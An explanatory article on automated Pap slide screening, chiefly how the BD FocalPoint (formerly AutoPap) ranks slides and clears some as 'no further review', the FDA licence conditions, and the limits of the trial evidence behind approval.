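# Automated cervical cytology screening and the no-further-review category

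## What does reading a Pap slide involve, and which parts were given to machines?

Automated cervical cytology screening uses computers to examine Pap test slides, which hold cells from the cervix (the neck of the womb), for signs of cancer or the changes that precede it. Cytoscreeners (called cytotechnologists in the United States), laboratory workers trained to find abnormal cells, have traditionally read these slides. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical devices, allowed a machine to take over part of that reading. The machine, now called the BD FocalPoint, scans each slide before any person does and can mark up to a quarter of them "no further review" (NFR). A laboratory may report an NFR slide as negative without anyone looking at it. A competing machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, directs a person to selected parts of every slide and clears none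 without human review.

A rule-out is a decision that a case is negative and needs no further examination. Whether a laboratory should trust a machine to make that decision depends a good deal on how well people make it.

### From the cervix to the glass

For a Pap test, a doctor or nurse scrapes or brushes cells from the surface of the cervix to check for precancer, which causes no symptoms but is treatable. George Papanicolaou and Herbert Traut described the test in 1941. By the late 1990s, the US death rate from invasive cervical cancer had fallen by 70%, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), a guide from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most of the women who still died of the disease had never had a Pap test or had gone five years without one.

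For decades the sample taker smeared the cells onto a glass slide. In this conventional smear, blood and mucus hide some cells, and others lie in thick clumps. In liquid-based cytology, the sample goes into a vial of preservative, and laboratory equipment lays the cells on the slide in a thin, even layer. ThinPrep, one of the two main brands, filters the cells onto the glass, while SurePath concentrates them first. In *MAVARIC*, the report of a British trial of both machines, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) credit liquid-based cytology with reducing unreadable English samples from 9% in 2004–5 to 2.9% in 2007–8.

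Engineers also had reason to want tidier slides. They had been trying to automate Pap reading since the 1950s, and Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2009), in *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, attribute much of their difficulty to thick, unevenly dried smears. But the first machines to reach American laboratories were still used on conventional smears.

### What the cytoscreener searches for

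England's laboratory guidance, *Cervical screening*, updated in July 2025, asks for at least 5,000 cells on a ThinPrep slide and 15,000 on a SurePath slide. A single abnormal cell among them is enough for an abnormal report. (English laboratories now read slides only from women whose samples first test positive for human papillomavirus, the virus behind nearly all cervical cancer.)

Most of the evidence is in the nucleus. The reader looks for an abnormal pattern in the chromatin, the DNA-bearing material that takes up the stain, and for nuclei that have irregular outlines or are too large for their cells. British laboratories call these changes dyskaryosis and grade them by the width of the nucleus relative to the cell body: low-grade below half, moderate between half and three quarters, and severe above that. The ratio alone is not enough to identify dyskaryosis, because inflammation and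 the thinning of the cervical lining after the menopause also produce cells with large nuclei. Under the English guidance, the reader must also see abnormal chromatin.

The CDC guide distinguishes two ways a woman with precancer can get a negative result. In a sampling error, the abnormal cells never reached the slide, so no human or machine reader could have found them. In a laboratory error, the cells are on the slide but the reader misses them, perhaps because there are only a few, blood covers them, or the reader's attention has slipped.

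Attention slips easily when there is so little to find. About 1.2% of the slides in the trial that Kitchener and colleagues ran showed moderate or severe dyskaryosis, close to the English average. Staff at the Sydney laboratory described in Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt's *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (1996) each read an average of 42 slides a day. At those rates, a cytoscreener sees a high-grade slide roughly every second day, and only a handful of cells on it may matter. To limit fatigue, British guidelines at the time of the trial recommended no more than five hours at the microscope a day, with a break at least every two hours. US federal rules allow at most 100 slides in 24 hours, and *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), from New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, would limit a reader of cervical slides to 80.

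### Grades on the slide and grades in the tissue

American laboratories report results using the Bethesda System. Its main categories for the flat cells that cover the cervix run from atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance (ASCUS), through low-grade and high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesions (LSIL and HSIL), to carcinoma. The British scale runs from borderline change through the grades of dyskaryosis to suspected invasive cancer.

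An abnormal slide result on either scale is a reason to look further, often by colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification and may take a biopsy. A pathologist then grades the tissue as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) 1, 2 or 3, according to how far abnormal cells extend up through the surface layer. Doctors usually treat CIN2 or worse (written CIN2+) and leave CIN1 untreated. The scales correspond approximately as follows:

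| American slide result | British slide result | Nearest tissue grade |
|---|---|---|
| ASCUS | Borderline change | No fixed counterpart |
| LSIL | Mild (now low-grade) dyskaryosis | CIN1 |
| HSIL | Moderate dyskaryosis | CIN2 |
| HSIL | Severe dyskaryosis | CIN3 |

Slide and biopsy results match only loosely in practice. Farnsworth and colleagues followed up 31 women whose slides showed LSIL and whose doctors had been advised to send them for colposcopy. Biopsy found a high-grade lesion in four and no lesion in two. These differences do not necessarily mean the slide reader made a mistake. A lesion can progress or regress between the two tests, the biopsy can miss its worst part, and pathologists disagree about tissue as well.

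So a study of a reading method has to choose its endpoint, either what experts see on the slide or disease found in the tissue. If the endpoint is what experts see, a negative reading counts as correct even when the sample missed the abnormal cells, because there was nothing on the slide to find. Disease in the tissue is closer to what matters to the woman, but women with negative slides seldom have biopsies, so disease that every reader missed isn't counted.

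### How people check one another

Press reports of careless laboratories in the 1980s helped bring about a US law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Under CLIA, a laboratory must have a qualified person reread at least 10% of the slides that its cytotechnologists read as negative.

In an example from the CDC guide, a laboratory screens 1,000 slides and finds 20 positives. Someone rereads the other 980 and finds five more. The false-negative rate is the missed positives divided by all positives, 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, even though more than 99% of the slides the laboratory called negative really were negative. The guide recommends an investigation when the false-negative rate reaches about 20%. The best that manual reading can achieve is around 5%.

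Under the 10% rule, that laboratory would rescreen a random 98 of its 980 negative slides, which would contain half a missed case on average. The rule can expose a bad laboratory over time, but about nine in ten missed cases are never rescreened.

British laboratories chose rapid review, in which a second person spends about 90 seconds looking over the whole of every slide reported as negative or inadequate. English laboratories also use such checks to score their staff, and expect a first reader to catch more than 95% of high-grade slides and more than 90% of all abnormal ones. These scores are somewhat too high, because they leave out abnormalities that both the first reader and the reviewer missed.

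Repeated testing is the other safeguard. If one reading misses a quarter of lesions, three yearly tests in a row will all miss the same lesion only 1.6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). This CDC calculation assumes that the three misses are independent, which is optimistic because a lesion that sheds few cells one year may well shed few the next.

### Measuring a reader

Suppose that two methods each read the same slides from 10,000 women, of whom 100 have CIN2+. The numbers are invented.

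| | CIN2+, called abnormal | CIN2+, called negative | No CIN2+, called abnormal | No CIN2+, called negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 20 | 400 | 9,500 |
| Method B | 72 | 28 | 350 | 9,550 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with disease whose slides a method classifies as abnormal. It is 80% for A and 72% for B. Specificity is the share of women without disease whose slides it classifies as negative. It is 96.0% (9,500 of 9,900) for A and 96.5% for B. Relative sensitivity is the number of cases one method detects divided by the number the other detects on the same slides, so B's sensitivity relative to A is 72/80, or 0.90.

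Negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are truly free of disease. It is 99.8% for A (9,500 of 9,520) and 99.7% for B, a small difference even though B misses 40% more disease. A method that called every slide negative without scanning any would still score 99%. High negative predictive values are therefore easy to achieve wherever disease is rare, and a claim that a machine's negatives are "over 99% correct" means little unless the reader knows how many of the women had disease.

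Nobody running a real trial knows that the true total is 100, because most women with negative results never have a biopsy. But the total is the denominator of both sensitivities and cancels in their ratio, the relative sensitivity, so a trial can compare two methods fairly without knowing it. The ratio doesn't show how much disease both methods missed.

### Three jobs for a machine

A machine can recheck slides that a person has already read as negative, guide a person to the parts of a slide most worth looking at, or clear slides that nobody will then read. The consequences of missing an abnormal slide differ greatly among these jobs. If a rechecking machine misses one, the laboratory is no worse off than it was without the machine. In guided reading, a person still looks at part of the slide and may notice the abnormality. When a machine clears an abnormal slide, the woman's disease goes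 undetected until her next test, unless the laboratory happens to pull the slide for a quality check.

American regulators first approved machines for rechecking slides. Laboratories using PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems of Suffern, New York, sent their slides to a scanning centre. There, an automated microscope photographed them and a neural network (a program that learns from examples to classify images) chose the 128 most suspicious images from each slide. A cytologist then reviewed these images on a monitor and went back to the glass slide if anything seemed wrong. The FDA approved the system on 8 November 1995 as an aid to rescreening smears already reported as negative, according to the agency's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996).

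In Sydney, Farnsworth and colleagues used PAPNET to recheck 54,658 smears that their own staff had read as normal. They reclassified 266 as abnormal, mostly low-grade, and biopsies confirmed 22 high-grade lesions that the first reading had missed. The study had no comparison group of slides given a second human reading instead, so it may show the value of a second look more than the value of the machine. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, an item in a trade newsletter, reported that the FDA later let the manufacturer advertise a direct comparison, based on a study of over 16,000 patients. The permitted claim was that a PAPNET recheck would find at least 7.1 times as many missed abnormal smears as a second human reading of the same number of slides.

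The Sydney team also ran 1,022 known abnormal slides through PAPNET. All 124 with high-grade lesions or cancer came out as abnormal, but 112 of the milder ones came out as negative. In a recheck, those 112 errors would have done no harm, because a person had already identified the slides as abnormal. If PAPNET had been the only check, 11% of the slides in that sample would have been wrongly reported as negative.

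Pantanowitz and colleagues say PAPNET left the American market mainly because of its cost per abnormal case and its awkward logistics. Its US launch price was $18 a slide, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEUROMEDICAL SYSTEMS' LAUNCHING PAPNET ANALYZER DEC. 1*. At the Sydney yield of one confirmed high-grade lesion per roughly 2,500 slides, each lesion found would cost about $45,000, though this is a rough figure because it combines an American price with an Australian result.

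The AutoPap 300 QC, from NeoPath of Redmond, Washington, won approval slightly earlier, on 29 September 1995. It was also approved only for rechecking, and FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) restricts it to conventional smears that a person had already classified as within normal limits. Both companies planned to move beyond rechecking. Neuromedical Systems planned trials of PAPNET as a first reader, and NeoPath had told investors before its first approval that an "AutoPap Screener" would follow the quality-control model, as The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath* reported.

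NeoPath changed its algorithm, and in 1998 the FDA approved the AutoPap as a primary screener for conventional smears. Approval for SurePath slides followed in 2001. NeoPath merged with AutoCyte, the company behind what became SurePath, to form TriPath Imaging, which dropped the 300 QC in favour of the new system. TriPath's business later passed to Becton Dickinson (BD), and the AutoPap became the BD FocalPoint. The shared AutoPap name can mislead, because the 300 QC was never approved to clear a slide.

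Of these machines, only the later AutoPap and its successor, the FocalPoint, cleared slides. FocalPoint can do so because it scores every slide and ranks it against the others. For slides that need review, its guided-reading station takes a person to 10 small areas, or fields of view. The ThinPrep Imaging System, now a Hologic product, takes the reader to 22 fields. It does not score slides, as Kitchener and colleagues point out, so it cannot rank them or set any aside unread.

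## How does FocalPoint decide that a slide needs no human reader?

FocalPoint photographs a slide through a microscope, measures the cells in the photographs and reduces the measurements to a single score. A higher score means the slide is more likely to contain abnormal cells. Software then ranks the slide against others and classifies the lowest-ranked slides, up to a quarter of those the machine can process, as "no further review". AccessGUDID's *BD FocalPoint*, an entry in the US register of medical devices, lists the hardware as little more than a high-speed video microscope and a digital camera.

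Engineers at NeoPath explained much of that software in patents from the 1990s. Those patents describe the software of the AutoPap 300 QC generation, which rechecked slides, not the altered algorithm of the 1998 primary screener. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for the device also lists two dozen supplements to the original approval, though a supplement does not necessarily change the algorithm. The patents are therefore a good guide to the method, but the exact rules in today's FocalPoint are proprietary and may differ from those in the patents.

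### Two scans

A mechanical handler takes the slide from its tray, a reader scans the bar code, and motors position the slide under the lens. *Cytological slide scoring apparatus*, by Lee, Wilhelm and colleagues, describes a design in which a touch sensor can also press the slide's four corners to check that it lies flat.

The first scan uses a low-power (4x) lens and mainly serves to direct the second. The computer divides each low-power image into the smaller fields that a 20x lens will cover. It gives every field two rankings, one for the chance that it holds isolated abnormal cells and one for the chance that it holds groups of cells worth analysing. It also marks the edges of air bubbles, because cells inside a bubble may not look as they should, and ignores anything beyond the edge of the cover slip. The 20x scan then follows the rankings. The high-power analysis never examines cells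 in areas that the first scan excludes, however abnormal they are.

At high power, three programs examine each image in turn. The single-cell program looks for nuclei that don't overlap and sorts them into normal cells, potentially abnormal cells, and artefacts such as dirt and debris. The group program looks for clusters. Some of these are harmless cells from the cervical canal, and their presence suggests that the doctor sampled the right place. The thick-group program handles clumps so dense that individual nuclei are hard to make out. A final step combines the results for the field and counts, for example, how many suspicious groups lie in the same field as suspicious single cells.

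### From a dark spot to a suspicious cell

All three programs work in roughly the same way. They first separate objects from the background by brightness and edge sharpness, and record which pixels belong to each object. They then take measurements of each object, called features, which include size, shape, texture, context and optical density (how much light the stained material blocks), according to *Apparatus for automated identification of thick cell groupings on a biological specimen*, another of the NeoPath patents. These features are numerical versions of the signs a cytoscreener looks for.

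The last step is classification. For thick groups, the patent describes cut-offs on single features and decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests. A tree might test whether a nucleus exceeds a certain area and, if it does, whether its texture is coarser than a certain value. Some tests use a weighted sum of several features instead of a single feature.

NeoPath set these rules by training on examples. Cytotechnologists labelled images of cells, and engineers used the labels to build a first classifier, which they installed in a machine. They ran new slides through it, collected the objects it misclassified, and used those to train the next version.

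Classifiers that flag individual cells needed very low error rates. Lee and colleagues point out that an abnormal slide may hold over 100,000 normal cells and as few as 10 abnormal ones. A classifier that finds all 10 but wrongly flags one normal cell in 10,000 would flag 20 cells on that slide, 10 of them normal, and 10 on a healthy slide of the same size. That difference is weak evidence of abnormality because slides vary so much in the number and condition of their cells.

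This is presumably why the slide's score reflects more than the number of potentially cancerous cells. According to *Apparatus for the identification of free-lying cells*, the software combines that number with measures of how confidently it classified objects at each stage. It also uses stain measurements from intermediate cells, a common type of normal cell, which roughly indicate how dark healthy cells look on that slide.

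NeoPath then trained the slide score much as it had trained the cell classifiers, this time on whole slides with known diagnoses. The training set held 4,174 slides from 10 laboratories, according to Lee, Wilhelm and colleagues (1997), in *AutoPap System Performance in Screening for Low Prevalence and Small Cell Abnormalities*. They examined whether the score worked on difficult slides, those with only a few abnormal cells or with unusually small ones. They report similar sensitivity whether abnormal cells were scarce or plentiful, and no significant difference between the small-cell slides and slides from cancers and advanced precancers with abnormal cells of ordinary size. Scores rose with the severity of the diagnosis.

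These results are encouraging, but they come from the machine's designers, and some of the data came from slides used to train the score. Finding no significant difference also does not prove that two groups perform equally, particularly for slides as uncommon as these.

### Slides the machine turns away

A score means little if the image was out of focus or the stain was unlike anything in the training set. The software therefore calculates a separate suitability score. This score is based on the area under bubbles, the thickness of the cover slip and the stain, as well as measures of the machine's performance, such as the percentage of fields it brought into focus.

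The test is deliberately conservative. If stain measurements in training ranged from 3 to 4, a slide that measures 2 fails, even though the classifiers might have classified it correctly. NeoPath aimed to reject no more than 5% of slides from a laboratory that worked within the machine's design conditions.

Real laboratories can do worse. Vassilakos, Petignat and colleagues (2002), in *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, ran 9,665 liquid-based slides from Geneva through the AutoPap, which rejected 977 of them, or 10.1%. Human readers had found abnormalities on 12 of the rejected slides (1.2%), including one high-grade lesion. That rate is lower than the roughly 4% among accepted slides, but too high for a laboratory to treat a rejected slide as negative. In the MAVARIC trial, Kitchener and colleagues used the manual result whenever an automated reading failed, reasoning that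 a working laboratory would do the same.

### What the laboratory gets back

FocalPoint reports a category for each slide. Vassilakos and colleagues list the categories as no further review, review, process review and rerun. Kitchener and colleagues also describe a category for quality control.

| Output | Which slides | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No further review | The lowest-ranked, up to 25% of those successfully processed | The laboratory may report them as negative unread |
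| Review, quintiles 1 to 5 | All other successfully processed slides, in five equal ranks with the most suspicious in quintile 1 | A person reads them |
| Quality control review | Slides that the machine selects for a second human reading | A person searches the whole slide |
| Process review | Slides with a technical problem | A person reads them without the machine's help |
| Rerun | Slides that need another scan | Staff put them through the machine again |

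The categories overlap in that slides for quality control review are also ranked. BD says its "Directed QC" feature selects the slides most likely to be abnormal. The random 10% recheck under CLIA, by contrast, is as likely to select a slide with no suspicious cells as one full of them.

In Geneva, the report also gave each slide's individual rank as a fraction and as a percentage. A cytoscreener can tell from a quintile 1 rank that the machine scored the slide as more suspicious than most, but not which measurement led to that rank.

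A low rank also does not mean that the woman is free of human papillomavirus. Vassilakos and colleagues tested 909 of the Geneva samples and found the virus in 9.8% of those with slides in quintiles 1 to 3 and in 9.3% of the rest. The score reflects how the cells look, and infected cells can look normal. Harmless changes that resemble precancer can also push a healthy woman's slide up the ranking.

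### Where the line falls

NeoPath's engineers rejected the method of simply clearing every slide below a chosen score. Lee, Nelson and colleagues (1997) explain in *Method for Cytological System Dynamic Normalization* that scores depend on more than disease. Darker stain raises the score of a normal slide, and stain varies between laboratories and between batches in the same laboratory. Patients also vary, so a laboratory that serves a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases will see more abnormal slides and more inflammation on its normal ones.

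If the cutoff were fixed, a dark batch of stain would send healthy slides to human readers unnecessarily. A pale batch would be worse, because abnormal slides could fall below the cutoff and get no human review.

The patent's solution is to use adjustable score thresholds. When engineers install the machine, they run 300 normal and 200 abnormal slides from the laboratory's own archive, none more than a year old. They then set two thresholds so that 10% of the normal slides score above the upper one, Q, and 19% score above the lower one, T. A person reviews any new slide that scores above either threshold, and a slide that scores below T counts as normal.

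This example would clear 81% of normal slides, far more than the FDA later allowed. It would suit a rechecking machine, which only has to pick out a minority of slides for a second look. The same procedure works for any percentage, however, and it continues after installation:

1. A slide that scores above Q goes to a person and has no effect on the lines. A run of glaringly abnormal slides therefore can't drag the cut-off upward.
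2. Any other slide joins the pool. The software recalculates T so that a constant proportion of the pool lies above it. For normal slides that proportion is about a tenth, because 9 of the 90 in every 100 that fall below Q lie above T.
3. The pool gives the latest 300 slides four votes each, the 600 before them two votes each, and the 1,200 before those one vote each. Each batch thus has 1,200 votes, and T adapts to new conditions without lurching after a few odd slides.
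4. The software compares the share of slides above Q with the share it expected. If the two differ by more than 5%, it adjusts Q. If they differ by more than 20%, or if either line has drifted more than 20% from its original value, the laboratory must calibrate the machine again.

A hypothetical example shows what the fourth step can catch. Suppose 1% of a laboratory's slides are abnormal, and 90% of the abnormal slides and 10% of the normal ones score above Q. The expected share above Q is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.8%. If the laboratory takes on a new clinic and the abnormal share doubles to 2%, the share above Q rises to 11.6%. That is 7% more than expected, enough to require an adjustment to Q. If 4% of slides are abnormal, the share above Q reaches 13.2%, which is 22% more than expected and requires a full recalibration.

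The smaller of these changes is more worrying. Lee and colleagues judged that a mismatch in the share above Q would probably come from a change in how normal slides look, so their remedy resets Q to fit the new slides. That is the right correction for a darker stain but the wrong one for an increase in disease. If disease has increased, raising Q lets higher-scoring slides into the pool, T rises as a result, and the machine clears some slides that it would have sent to a person a month earlier. The software cannot reliably distinguish the two causes from the scores alone.

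How closely the 1998 machine followed this scheme isn't public, but its ranks do seem to be shares of the slides it processed. If the machine clears the full 25%, the five quintiles divide the other 75% and hold 15% each. Quintiles 1 to 3 should then contain 45% of the slides, and quintiles 4 and 5 and the cleared slides should contain the other 55%. The actual figures in Geneva were 46% and 54%. In the Manchester trial run by Kitchener and colleagues, the machine cleared 22%, a little below the 25% ceiling.

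"No further review" therefore means that a slide looked less suspicious than most others the laboratory had processed, so the same slide could go unread in one laboratory and be sent to a cytoscreener in another. If a machine always clears the least suspicious quarter, it will clear 250 of every 1,000 slides, whether the 1,000 include 10 abnormal slides or 100.

### What the 1998 licence allowed

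The FDA approved the AutoPap as a primary screener on 5 May 1998, after a trial of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories (*FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*, Oncology NEWS International). The approval statement, reproduced in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, restricts the machine in four ways, each of which makes sense given how the machine works.

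**At most 25% of successfully processed slides may go unread.** This limits the harm from a bad ranking, even if nobody has noticed the problem. Suppose 120 of 10,000 slides are high-grade, about the proportion in the Manchester trial. If the score were worthless and the machine cleared a quarter of the slides at random, it would clear about 30 of the 120. With a working score, it should clear far fewer. The limit also keeps the machine to the easy cases, because roughly 19 in 20 screening slides are negative and people still read most of those.

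The total includes only "successfully processed" slides, not those the machine rejects, so a laboratory with many rejects can't make up its quota by clearing more of the remaining slides.

**At least 15% of slides must go for a second manual review.** A second reader may catch what the first one missed. The laboratory therefore leaves the least suspicious slides unread but reads some of the others twice. If the machine chooses the second-review slides well, the process could find as much disease as manual reading does, even if a few abnormal slides go unread. When the machine clears a full quarter of slides, one quintile of the remainder is also 15% of the total. Given BD's account of how Directed QC selects slides, the second-review slides are probably much the same as those in quintile 1.

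**Only conventional smears were eligible at first.** NeoPath had trained its classifiers on smears, and rules that work on a smear may fail unnoticed on a liquid-based slide. In a later supplement, the FDA lifted this restriction for AutoCyte PREP, the liquid-based method that became SurePath. The text hosted on PubAnnotation shows that the other three limits stayed the same.

**The laboratory must exclude slides that it designates "high risk".** The machine assesses only the cells on the slide, not the woman's history. A laboratory might know that she had an abnormal result last year or that she has been bleeding, and either fact makes a low score less reassuring. As an invented example, suppose that a cut-off clears 25% of normal slides and 5% of abnormal ones. In a group of women of whom 1% have abnormal slides, about one cleared slide in 500 is abnormal. In a group where 10% do, it is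 about one in 46. A cleared slide is about eleven times as likely to be abnormal in the second group, even though the machine performs identically in both.

This last limit depends heavily on the laboratory, because the approval statement leaves each laboratory to decide which slides are high risk. If a request form omits a woman's last abnormal result, the laboratory could run her slide through the machine with everyone else's.

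### A thousand slides

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 slides loaded after a laboratory had set aside its high-risk ones. The machine clears the most slides the licence allows and sends the fewest it allows for a second reading. The first column uses a rejection rate close to Geneva's, and the second uses NeoPath's 5% target.

| | 10% rejected | 5% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the machine, then read by a person | 100 | 50 |
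| Unread | 225 | 237 |
| Read once | 540 | 570 |
| Read twice | 135 | 143 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first column, the machine successfully processes 900 slides. A quarter of these is 225 and 15% is 135, which leaves 540 that get one human reading each.

The machine saves less labour than the headline figure of 25% suggests. In the first column, people carry out 910 readings: 100 for rejected slides, 540 for other slides read once, and 270 for slides read twice. Without the machine, they would read all 1,000 slides once and recheck 10% of the negative ones, for a total of just under 1,100. Even if the machine's second review fully replaces that recheck, the laboratory saves about 17% of its readings.

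## What evidence persuaded the FDA to let slides go unread?

The FDA based its decision on a large trial that compared an entirely manual laboratory practice with one built around the AutoPap, using the same slides. The AutoPap practice left a quarter of the slides unread and still found more abnormal slides than the manual practice. But it also included a better-targeted second reading of suspicious slides, which could account for the whole gain. The trial therefore supports the AutoPap practice as a whole much more strongly than it supports leaving slides unread.

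### From rejection to approval

NeoPath applied on 24 February 1995 to sell the AutoPap for rechecking slides. The Hematology and Pathology Devices Panel, which advises the FDA, backed the application on 8 August, and the agency approved it on 29 September. On 6 June 1996, the agency received NeoPath's supplement requesting approval to use the machine for the first reading as well.

The same panel recommended against that supplement in September 1996. The Gray Sheet reported that the panel wanted additional prospective studies comparing the AutoPap's review with cytologists' review. A prospective study takes slides as they reach the laboratory, so it includes the usual large majority of negatives and the usual share of poor smears. A retrospective study uses archived slides, and the ones selected can be easier or more clear-cut. In *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994),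 the FDA had already told manufacturers that it would treat retrospective studies only as tests of feasibility.

Japan approved the AutoPap for primary screening in March 1997. That August, NeoPath amended its FDA application with prospective data it had collected from about 31,500 slides, according to The Gray Sheet. In December, CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* still listed no machine with American approval for primary screening.

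The panel met again on 28 January 1998. This time it voted 8 to 0 for approval with conditions, as The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening* reported. The FDA approved the supplement on 5 May 1998, 23 months after receiving it.

Trade press accounts of the vote do not list the panel's conditions. The 25% limit on unread slides was probably not one of them, because NeoPath had asked for that figure itself. Its chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report (1998), a newsletter for laboratory managers, that the company had made "a strategic decision" not to request the highest rate it thought the machine could handle. He expected approval for higher rates as the algorithm improved. The other limits in the licence also predate the vote. The 1995 approval already restricted the machine to conventional smears and did not let it replace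 a laboratory's special review of high-risk slides, and the 15% second reading came from the design of the trial.

### The same slides, read two ways

*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1998) is the main report of the trial. The slides first went through the laboratory's normal routine, in which a cytotechnologist read each one and a second person reread a random 10% as a quality check.

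The slides then went through the AutoPap. About 25%, the lowest-ranked, went straight to the archive as normal. Cytotechnologists read the other 75% with a report that gave each slide's rank, and about 15%, the highest-ranked, got a second human reading. (The Dark Report describes the 15% recheck as covering both the cleared slides and the rest. That conflicts with the trial's design, and with Nelson's own remark in the same article that a human never sees a cleared slide.)

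When the two practices disagreed about a slide's diagnosis or whether the sample was adequate, the slide went to what Wilbur and colleagues call a truth-determination process. They then compared each practice with the settled answer. AutoPap-assisted practice was superior for slides graded ASCUS or worse and for those graded LSIL or worse. It also had better specificity, and the two practices were equivalent at identifying unsatisfactory slides.

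The size of the gain is less clear. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* (1998) reports that in the trial the system helped catch "33% more abnormal cells", including two possible cancers that technicians had missed. The trial compared slides, so "cells" is presumably a slip. If assisted practice found 33% more abnormal slides, manual practice found at most 75% of all the abnormal slides, since 75 × 1.33 is already about 100. It would then have missed at least 25%, which exceeds the level at which the CDC's laboratory guide recommends an investigation. The figure may instead mean that assisted practice missed a third fewer abnormal slides, which would be a smaller gain.

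The slide counts also differ. NeoPath's application covered about 31,500 slides, but a companion paper, *AutoPap System Detection of Infections and Benign Cellular Changes* (Wilbur, Prey and colleagues, 1999), analyses 25,124. No account of the trial explains the difference of roughly 6,400, or a fifth of the total. The machine may have been unable to process some of these slides, but a rejection rate of 5% to 10% would account for only about 1,600 to 3,200. If NeoPath excluded the rest because they were poorly suited to the machine, the results would overstate its performance, but missing paperwork or slides from a separate study would make little difference. The FDA instructed companies in its guidance to account for every patient they excluded, so it may well have had an explanation.

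Oncology NEWS International reported that five laboratories took part in the trial. Wilbur's co-authors on the companion paper worked at five laboratories, which were probably the trial sites: SmithKline Beecham in St. Louis and Atlanta, the Permanente group in Berkeley, MDS in Toronto and Quest Diagnostics in Illinois.

### A look at the infections

The companion paper gives separate counts of infections for each practice, but not of precancer. Many laboratories mention infections such as candida, a yeast, when they report a Pap test. A slide that goes straight to the archive presumably yields no such report, so one effect of leaving slides unread might be that fewer infections are reported.

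| Finding | Total identified | Manual practice | Assisted practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All infections | 2,925 | 2,141 | 1,985 |
| Candida | 1,282 | 983 | 865 |
| Trichomonas | 343 | 293 | 275 |
| Shift in bacterial flora | 1,375 | 897 | 869 |
| Herpes | 14 | 9 | 11 |
| Actinomyces | 17 | 8 | 12 |

The assisted practice found fewer infections than the manual practice, although Wilbur and colleagues describe the overall detection results as statistically equivalent. They counted an infection as real if either practice reported it, so manual practice alone must have found 940 of the 2,925 (2,925 − 1,985) and the assisted practice alone 784. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two practices were equally good, those 1,724 infections would split more unevenly than about 903 to 821 only one time in twenty. "Equivalent" presumably means that the shortfall, about five percentage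 points, fell within a margin that the investigators considered acceptable.

Still, assisted practice found only 7% fewer infections in total while leaving about 25% of the slides unread. The 784 infections that only assisted practice found offset most of the 940 that only manual practice found. Infected slides may have tended to rank higher and so reached a human, or the cytotechnologists may have reported more infections on the slides they did read. The two explanations can't be distinguished from these totals, and the same problem affects the main result on abnormal slides.

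### How a practice can gain while its unread slides lose

The trial measured the combined effect of several differences between manual and assisted practice. In assisted practice, nobody read the lowest-ranked quarter of slides, which could only reduce the number of abnormal slides found. But more slides were read a second time, mainly the most suspicious ones, and the cytotechnologists knew each slide's rank and may have read the high-ranked slides more carefully. Either of these changes could increase the number of abnormal slides found.

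A hypothetical example shows how much the sum can hide. Suppose that 10,000 slides include 200 abnormal ones, and that any human reader recognises 80% of the abnormal slides they read. In manual practice, the first reading finds 160 and misses 40. A random 10% recheck covers about four of those 40, and the second reader recognises about three.

Now suppose the machine clears 2,500 slides and 10 of them are abnormal. The first reader finds 152 of the remaining 190 abnormal slides and misses 38. Because the recheck goes to the highest-ranked slides, assume it covers two thirds of those 38, or about 25. The second reader recognises 20 of them.

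| Practice | Abnormal slides left unread | Found at first reading | Added by recheck | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, with random recheck | 0 | 160 | 3 | 163 |
| Machine clears a quarter, with directed recheck | 10 | 152 | 20 | 172 |
| Machine clears a quarter less accurately, with directed recheck | 20 | 144 | 19 | 163 |
| People read everything, with directed recheck | 0 | 160 | 20 | 180 |

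With 10 abnormal slides in the unread group, the assisted practice finds nine more than manual practice does, and a trial would rightly call it superior. It would have found eight more still if someone had read the cleared slides. The machine could even clear 20 abnormal slides, a tenth of all those in the laboratory, before the assisted practice lost its advantage. (If it cleared slides at random, it would clear 50, so a result like this would at least show that the ranking works.)

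The objection is especially strong because directed rechecking was not new. The FDA had licensed it in 1995, and Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, describe how the machine selected slides for human quality control, producing a set with more abnormal slides than a random sample would contain. A laboratory could already get that benefit while still reading every slide. To test the new permission by itself, NeoPath would have had to compare the practice in the second row of the table with the one in the last row.

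There is a reasonable case for the comparison NeoPath made instead. A random 10% recheck was the legal minimum, and a woman whose laboratory did no more than that would be better off if it switched to a practice that found more disease. Leaving some slides unread also helps pay for the extra second readings. A laboratory that had to read everything and then reread 15% might decide not to buy the machine. The trial therefore made the right comparison for deciding whether the new practice should be allowed to replace the old one, but it doesn't establish that a slide marked "no further review" is as safe as one that a cytotechnologist has read.

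### How many abnormal slides were in the unread quarter?

About 6,300 of the 25,124 slides would have gone to the archive unread in the assisted practice. Many of the abnormal ones among them could still be counted, because cytotechnologists had already read every slide in the manual practice. If a cytotechnologist had called a slide abnormal and the machine had cleared it, the two practices disagreed and the slide went to truth determination.

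That count would be the most direct evidence on the no-further-review category. The pivotal paper's abstract gives the overall comparison but not the count, and the trade reports of the approval omit it too.

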